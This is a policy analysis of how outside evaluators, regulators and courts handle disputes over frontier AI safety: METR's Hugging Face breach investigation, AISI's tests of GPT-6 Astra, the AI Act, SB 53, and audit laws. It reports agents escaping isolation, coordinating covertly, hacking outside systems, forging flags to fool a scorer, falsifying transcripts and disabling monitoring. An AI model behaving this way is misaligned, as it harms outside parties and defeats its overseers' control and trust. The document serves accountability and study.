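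Anthropic revised, or planned to revise, both of its 2026 reports during METR's reviews, though it is unclear how many of the changes came from METR's criticism. Anthropic decided what to do with its models, while METR could still publish a further opinion. METR's review of the argument about automated research may have been of limited use, because neither the argument nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model that already existed when the review came out in May.

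### OpenAI, METR and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI and a team of outside investigators published separate reports on the Hugging Face breach on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

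The reports agree on the main events. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular software flaw and capture a hidden flag as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they used a shared software store to post messages to each other. An unreleased research model drove the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. METR estimated that the research model accounted for about 95 percent of the attacking agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 percent.

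By METR's count, roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical", but at most about 50 of those 533 stayed out.

Both sides partly blame impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

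OpenAI and METR gave different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's technical report similarly says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents found a way to produce any flag without doing the task. But they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag captured in the wrong way. They hoped to find other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that showed how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

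METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. OpenAI partly agrees. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but adds that many agents were still attacking days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

The motive matters because it affects what would prevent another attack. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could guard the answers better, but that would do little to stop agents that want to deceive whatever is judging them. Both sides found that the agents aimed their deception almost entirely at the automatic scorer, with little or no sign that they tried to fool people.

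The reports seem to contradict each other on whether agents tampered with the records that evaluators see. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it received, misrepresenting what they had done. METR described these as obvious, small-scale tests but could not rule out subtler cases.

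Both statements might be true if OpenAI meant only that nobody altered the logs after the system recorded them. A log can accurately record a false result that an agent made its tools return. METR's finding is still less reassuring, because such a log could mislead a monitor.

OpenAI called the breach an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Some of OpenAI's own evidence suggests that it was not an outlier. Agents had already built a message board in May, and serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs used to produce the research model. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited outside researchers who had found agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used another website to communicate for weeks. METR did not examine whether the breach was part of a wider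 pattern, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

The agreement also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that its production setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. METR thought OpenAI's hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

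Another reason for caution about the monitoring claim is that OpenAI may have used hindsight from the incident to improve its current monitors, as it did with the monitors in its investigation. If so, detecting this attack would be an easy test for the current monitors.

METR's account has limits too. Its team made three visits, totaling six days, and had only about 285 transcripts for most of the investigation. It received the fuller set on the last visit. OpenAI had blocked access to the research model, even for its own researchers, so METR could not run it to replay the attack under different conditions, as AISI later did with Mythos 5.

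OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR said these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

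METR also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and said this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it if it had.

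METR's count of the agents that used the board is probably more reliable than its account of their motives, because a simple text search found almost all of these agents, whereas explaining their motives required someone to interpret long and confusing transcripts. OpenAI's own investigation partly supports METR's account of the motives, which helps make up for this weakness.

Critics mostly blamed the terms of the investigation. Mother Jones called the investigation "not exactly a complete study". A commenter on METR's post about it wanted a neutral party to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

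Some of the most damaging findings came from OpenAI itself. On June 27, its staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents using the improvised message board but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the June 27 discovery as one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An outside investigation confined to METR's seven questions would not have assessed OpenAI's response to that discovery.

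OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also decided when its new safeguards were good enough to resume large-scale training, and resumed it two days after the reports came out.

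### AISI and GPT-6 Astra

The following month, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. With OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's later simulations, run to investigate the Mythos 5 incident, gave similar rates of 32 and 7 percent.

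OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion when it launched Astra on September 3, writing that its alignment evaluations showed Astra to be less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket, a software security company, reported in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that in one comparison Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

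The two models ranked in the opposite order on AISI's test from their order on OpenAI's. If AISI's test had simply been harsher, it should have made both models look worse without changing which one did better. Switching off the filters does not explain the reversal either, if AISI switched them off for both.

One possible explanation is that Astra behaved better only towards certain kinds of target. On September 9, OpenAI amended Astra's system card to clarify how one of its tests, which used bait targets, related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face breach. A model that has learned to leave alone the kind of target involved in a known incident may still attack a different kind. AISI's result could also partly reflect ability, since Astra is a much better hacker than Sol and may notice opportunities that Sol misses. Or Astra may have attacked because it correctly believed that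 the targets were simulated.

If the cause was narrow training, OpenAI's own tests made Astra look better than it was, whereas if Astra believed that nothing was real, AISI's tests made it look worse. AISI could learn more by running both models on OpenAI's test and its own, while varying how convincing the targets looked.

Socket notes that OpenAI's system card disclosed outside evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. But the launch announcement left these findings out, so anyone who read only the announcement would have had a much better impression of the model. OpenAI does not seem to have published a direct reply to AISI's September post.

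OpenAI could argue that customers use Astra with its filters on. If the filters stopped 95 percent of these attacks, the rate would fall from 29.2 percent to about 1.5 percent. That could be a good argument for releasing the product if someone had tested the filters against this behaviour. It would not show that the underlying model stays within its task, which matters inside OpenAI, where models may run with fewer safeguards.

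Senator Blumenthal's office also found OpenAI's disclosures about Astra less reassuring than the company did. It pointed to signs that the model concealed its thinking when it knew someone was monitoring it. But OpenAI had already explained that these findings came largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring.

AISI published its result 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI had already declared the model Critical for its hacking ability, but had published no limit on how often a model may attack targets outside its task. AISI's finding therefore did not cross any threshold, and there is no public sign that it changed the terms of Astra's release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month over a closely related fault, but no public evidence links that decision to AISI's work.

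### Sorting the disagreements

The disagreements in these cases were over facts, test conditions, thresholds and consequences, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Disagreement over | Examples | What could help settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Why the agents attacked Hugging Face; whether their tampering affected OpenAI's logs | Complete original records that both sides can inspect |
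| Test conditions | Apollo's demanding prompts; AISI's disabled filters; whether the Hugging Face breach was an outlier | Repeating the test on the released system and changing one condition at a time |
| Threshold | Whether a large acceleration of research counts before full automation; how often a model may attack without permission | A limit set before the test |
| Consequence | Whether Opus 4 needed another outside test before release; whether Astra's attack rate should have delayed it | A decision by someone with authority over the release |

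The evaluators and developers agreed on most of the facts. Anthropic accepted that its snapshot had schemed, and OpenAI accepted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The remaining factual disputes were narrow, but the evaluators could not resolve them alone because the developer held the records.

Arguments about test conditions were more common, and they tend to favour the developer because nearly every test differs from ordinary use, which almost always gives the developer a reason to discount a bad result. Often, someone could check whether the difference matters. For example, Anthropic could have asked Apollo to test the released Opus 4 with and without the demanding prompts. If the scheming had disappeared in both conditions, the result would have strongly supported Anthropic's claim that it had fixed the problem. If the scheming had persisted without the prompts, Anthropic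 would have needed another explanation.

Even if both sides had accepted AISI's test as realistic, they would have needed a threshold to decide whether Astra had failed. Judged only by the observed rates, both Astra and Sol would fail with a limit of 5 percent, only Astra would fail at 10 percent, and both would pass at 30 percent.

People can also agree on the evidence and the level of risk but disagree about what to do. METR accepted that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 was very low but not negligible, but people who share that view could disagree about whether any non-negligible risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Apollo was the only evaluator in these cases known to have recommended against a release, and Anthropic had no obligation to follow its advice.

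## What public authorities can test, decide and enforce

Some public authorities can stop a release or punish a developer afterwards, whereas Apollo could only advise Anthropic. To establish a failure and act on it, an authority needs the powers to test the system, determine what the results mean, and impose a consequence. Outside the European Union, different bodies usually hold these powers.

| Authority | Testing | Determination | Consequence |
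| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, but needs the developer's consent for closed models | None with legal effect | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, but needs the developer's consent for closed models | None with legal effect | None |
| European Commission | Yes, and it can demand access | Whether a developer broke the AI Act, and whether a model's risk calls for action | Ordered measures, withdrawal from the EU market, fines |
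| California Attorney General | No, but can subpoena documents | Can only make allegations | Only through a court or a settlement |
| US Federal Trade Commission | No, but can demand documents | Whether a company's practices were unfair or deceptive | Orders to stop, which courts can review |
| California courts | No, but they hear expert evidence | Whether a company broke the law | Injunctions and penalties |

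### Government institutes that test but do not rule

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament allows it to demand access to a model, so it relies on agreements with developers to access unreleased systems. When the government launched the institute in 2023, it said the institute was "not a regulator" and that its evaluations were not meant to designate any system as safe.

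The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can publish measurements and guidelines, but it cannot order a company to change a model or delay a release. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. The department asked it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security.

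The two institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic had released it. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks to get past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. A certifier might have called this a failure, but the institutes described their findings as preliminary and gave no verdict.

Institutes don't need a developer's consent to test an open-weight model, because they can download it. In September 2025, the American center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The center reported these shortcomings bluntly but had no power to restrict the models. It is part of the US government and depends on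 mostly American developers for access, so readers have some reason to ask whether it would be as blunt about them as it was about a foreign competitor.

The institutes have good reasons not to issue verdicts. Developers might stop cooperating with a body whose verdict could block a product, and the institutes doubt that the science can justify confidently passing a model. A government that had passed a model would also share the blame if the model later caused a disaster.

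But the lack of a verdict can benefit the developer. If a company truthfully announces that a government institute tested its model, customers may assume that the model passed. The UK institute's finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks was clearly unfavourable, but OpenAI was still free to decide how it would affect the release.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act gives one authority the power to test, decide and enforce. The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

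Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it does so through the European AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. In a full case, it would probably use them in this order:

1. Alert (Article 90). A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must explain its reasons. The Commission can also act without an alert.
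2. Request for information (Article 91). The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
3. Evaluation (Article 92). The AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and can demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.
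4. Measures (Article 93). The Commission can tell the developer to meet its obligations, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Fine (Article 101). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer that broke the rules intentionally or negligently, gave misleading information, refused access to the model, or ignored a measure. Article 93 describes the measures as requests, but the threat of a fine makes them much closer to orders. The developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

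The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests information, access or measures. If, during talks over measures, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. This could produce safeguards much faster than a legal dispute, but the public might never learn whether the original model would have failed the evaluation.

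Under these rules, a developer can fail even if its model is harmless, because evaluating a model badly is itself a breach. This shifts some of the burden of proof to the developer. If the developer's tests are too weak to show whether its model can help with a biological weapon, the Commission can act on that without first proving that the model is dangerous. But the Commission needs evidence from an evaluation to order safeguards against a particular systemic risk.

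The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after declaring it Critical, and five steps with consultations and deadlines could hardly be completed in that time. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are also remedies for models on the market, so they suit a released product much better than the experimental model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

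The Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months, and it is unclear whether it has taken a formal step against any model.

### When the Code of Practice calls for an outside evaluator

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, but it lets them run the evaluations themselves. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI has signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

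Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The code allows two exceptions.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model must not create materially different ways to cause the harm, score higher on relevant quick benchmarks, or have any known differences that would raise the risk. This saves evaluators from repeating their work on every minor update, but the developer makes the comparison itself.

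Quick benchmarks may also miss changes in behaviour. In the UK institute's simulations, Mythos 5 attacked outside targets far more often than its successor, Mythos 5.1. If the order had been reversed, a developer comparing their general abilities might not have noticed the increase in attacks.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An exception like this is probably necessary because there are so few evaluators. But a developer could also fail to find one because it offered little access and demanded approval of the final report.

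The code also asks signatories to give some outside researchers free access after release, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories promise not to retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules. This promise comes close to the "safe harbor" that researchers at the 2024 workshop wanted.

Under the code, an outside evaluator still can't declare that a model has failed. Its results go into a report that the developer sends to the AI Office. Unlike readers of a system card, the AI Office can demand missing details and test the model itself.

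### SB 53 and the developer's own promises

California instead holds large developers to rules they write themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a different safety bill the year before, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* explains that the new bill built on a report by experts Newsom had asked to study the subject.

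SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

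Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its safety framework risked mainly embarrassment. A court can now decide whether the developer followed the framework, but it would apply the developer's own threshold, however high or vague.

Enforcing developers' own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that scores above 60 percent on a test, and another promises to use its "holistic judgment". If both release a model that scores 70 percent, only the first has clearly broken its promise. The law requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can at least see when a promise has been weakened.

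### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 shows how much can depend on a framework's wording. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated its hacking ability as High. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

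OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required these safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

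If the framework required the safeguards for every model treated as High in hacking, OpenAI broke it if the safeguards were missing, regardless of the model's autonomy. If OpenAI's reading is right, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for this, so it relied on "proxy evaluations" and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the autonomy was absent, since an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

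In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as High in hacking without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold, but accepted indirect tests as enough to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A company can have good reasons for treating the two abilities differently, because some indirect tests are much more informative than others. But anyone enforcing the framework would need to know how much evidence it requires before OpenAI can treat a dangerous ability as absent.

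SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. OpenAI's claim that the framework was ambiguous might therefore be a good defence against an accusation that it misled the public about its compliance. The claim would be less useful if a court found that the framework plainly required the safeguards and that OpenAI had left them out.

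The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the allegation remains unproven. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires companies only to adopt a safety plan of their choice, describe it honestly and follow it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what happened during its tests. In August, the state had opened a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and it served a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorneys general from several states had also demanded answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

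A subpoena gives the state a legal right to information that outside evaluators usually have to negotiate for. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could ask about incidents that OpenAI had kept outside METR's investigation, but he alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered the office's "detailed questions" about the incidents.

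California Attorney General Bonta filed the suit on November 16 against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He makes the factual allegations on "information and belief", which means he believes them but has not yet proved them.

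The complaint covers several incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face:

- OpenAI's agents allegedly gained unauthorised access to or attacked databases of widely used code, informational websites, and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that the state dates access to non-public data on Australian government websites to June.
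- A swarm of experimental agents allegedly broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.
- OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
- OpenAI allegedly told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

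IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that nobody has confirmed they were 80 separate cyberattacks. A loss of control could be anything from an agent opening a forbidden website to one taking over a server. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. But *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the number exceeds what OpenAI had disclosed publicly, which suggests that the state's questions produced new information.

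SB 53 might not have revealed all these cases. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 incidents could have met neither set of conditions.

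### What a court would have to find

The complaint's caption cites two older California laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and proving any one of the three is enough. A practice can be "unlawful" because it breaches another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

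To show that OpenAI acted fraudulently in this sense, the state would have to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. Bonta alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments but didn't follow its own policies. The court could compare those promises with the company's records, including those of its June decision not to stop an evaluation after staff found agents using an improvised message board. The court would not need to decide whether any model had crossed a danger threshold.

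This kind of claim can also give voluntary promises some legal force. The White House agreement that OpenAI signed in September is nonbinding, as Huo notes. But if a company falsely told the public that it was following such an agreement, a state could try to show that the statement was deceptive.

The nuisance claim would require more judgment about safety. The state would have to show that OpenAI's conduct substantially and unreasonably interfered with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe tests benefit society too little to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online. The judge might therefore have to decide how much monitoring and isolation a developer must have in place before running a dangerous test.

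That decision could affect the quality of safety evaluations. Bonta objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections when it trains its models and experiments with them. But an order to keep all safeguards on during tests would make false passes more likely, because refusals can hide what a model can do. Secure networks and close monitoring would reduce the danger without hiding the model's abilities. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

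In a civil case like this, the state generally needs to show that its version of the facts is more likely true than not. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it could still be hard to meet if important records are incomplete or depend on an AI's interpretation of millions of words of transcripts.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 for each violation, separately for each defendant. The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 combined, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every person reached by a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money.

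OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. In a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the company's technical and independent reports on the attack, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

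Other companies' failures do not show whether OpenAI's statements about its own testing were true. But OpenAI has a point about its competitors, because Anthropic's models have also broken into real organisations during tests, and an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic. Four days before the state sued, four nonprofits brought a private suit under the same competition law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

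The suit could also discourage developers from reporting safety problems. Associated Press reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A developer that never looked for such behaviour, or never wrote about it, would leave a state with less evidence to use. Bonta would presumably reply that OpenAI disclosed too little, since he also accuses it of withholding the full list of incidents. A legal duty to report such incidents would weaken the incentive to stay silent, because failing to report would also break the law.

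By early December, the case was still at an early stage, and no court appeared to have ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### The federal inquiry

Federal authorities could act against several companies at once. Reuters reported on September 30 that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. An inquiry does not mean the agency has found wrongdoing.

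The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over documents and act against unfair or deceptive practices. It could, for example, challenge a developer that released a model after making misleading claims about its safety tests. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the injury. The agency generally can't impose a civil penalty for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

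## Laws that require auditors or license verifiers

Regulators such as the FTC mostly step in after something has gone wrong. Some lawmakers want private auditors to check developers regularly instead. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California will designate qualified auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. New York neither designates auditors nor requires anyone to hire one. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require audits nationwide and license the organisations that assess the largest developers.

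Some of these laws have auditors check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, while others would have them judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test each model's hacking ability with a budget of 10 million tokens, and does so. The model scores below the developer's threshold, but would have scored above it with 100 million tokens. An auditor who checks only compliance should pass the developer, even though its model is dangerous. A developer can also fail a compliance audit with a harmless model, for example by changing its framework without publishing its reasons in time.

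GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks would probably have mattered little in a compliance audit, because OpenAI had published no limit on them. An audit would have been more useful in the dispute over what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
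| Who is audited | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Anyone who volunteers | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Criteria | The Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including whether the developer follows its own framework | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The developer's own framework | Whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |
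| Who selects and pays | The developer | The client, normally the developer | The developer | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other; fee cannot depend on the result | No operational or management dependence; fee cannot depend on the result | Same as Illinois | Independence from the AI industry, under rules still to be written |
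| Who receives an adverse report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | No recipient specified | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to federal officials | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy |
| What can follow | A lawsuit and fines | Nothing automatic | A lawsuit, fines and a court order | Recommended corrections; a government order if the danger is imminent |

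### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits and the duty to publish and follow a safety framework start a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied". The lead auditor signs the report, which must describe and explain any material deviation, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The Act does not define substantial compliance, so two auditors could find the same missed test and disagree about whether the developer passed.

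The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, plus any other materials the auditor reasonably needs. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act does not expressly give the auditor access to employees or computer systems. A reluctant developer might therefore argue that it only has to provide documents, although an auditor could hardly assess internal controls without talking to the people who run them.

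The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Even if those officials ask for access to the report, the Act lets the developer redact trade secrets and security details. The Attorney General could presumably seek the redacted passages through an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect that they mattered.

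An adverse report carries no penalty by itself. Only the Attorney General can sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2 percent of it for a first violation, and the cost would be negligible for the largest developers. They might care more about a published report that they had broken their promises.

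Audits are also annual, so an auditor might not examine a release like Astra's until months afterwards. The Act gives neither the auditor nor the state the power to hold back a model in the meantime.

Illinois law forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, though the developer may pay for the audit. The law does not define "financial interest". Accenture's partnership with Anthropic seems to count, since Accenture helps sell Claude. But if the term covers only ownership, Accenture might still qualify as Anthropic's auditor.

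Even a strict reading of the Act would leave much of the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their pollution auditors. The Act does not assign auditors at random, require anyone to repeat their work, or limit how many years a developer can keep the same one. A developer could not offer a bonus for a favourable report, but it could replace an auditor that wrote a harsh one.

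It is also unclear who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a Chicago Tribune column, argue that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for financial statements but not for frontier AI frameworks. But it lets an auditor bring in outside technical experts, so an accounting firm could check the company's records and controls while specialists judged whether its staff had run the tests they promised.

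### New York's law without an audit

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also applies from January 1, 2027. The governor signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The State Senate's text of the act has sections on transparency, incident reporting and disclosure statements, but none on audits.

A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When it releases a model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law sets no standard for an evaluator's independence. It also does not require the developer to publish an evaluator's full report, so readers may learn that an outsider took part but not whether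 the outsider thought the model was safe.

New York relies more on a public supervisor. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will monitor compliance, and large developers will share its operating costs. This resembles the pooled funding that reformers want for evaluators, because a company pays its share whatever the office concludes. The office will also receive summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from large developers' internal use of their models. These summaries could be valuable for models like GPT-6.1 Astra that never reach the public.

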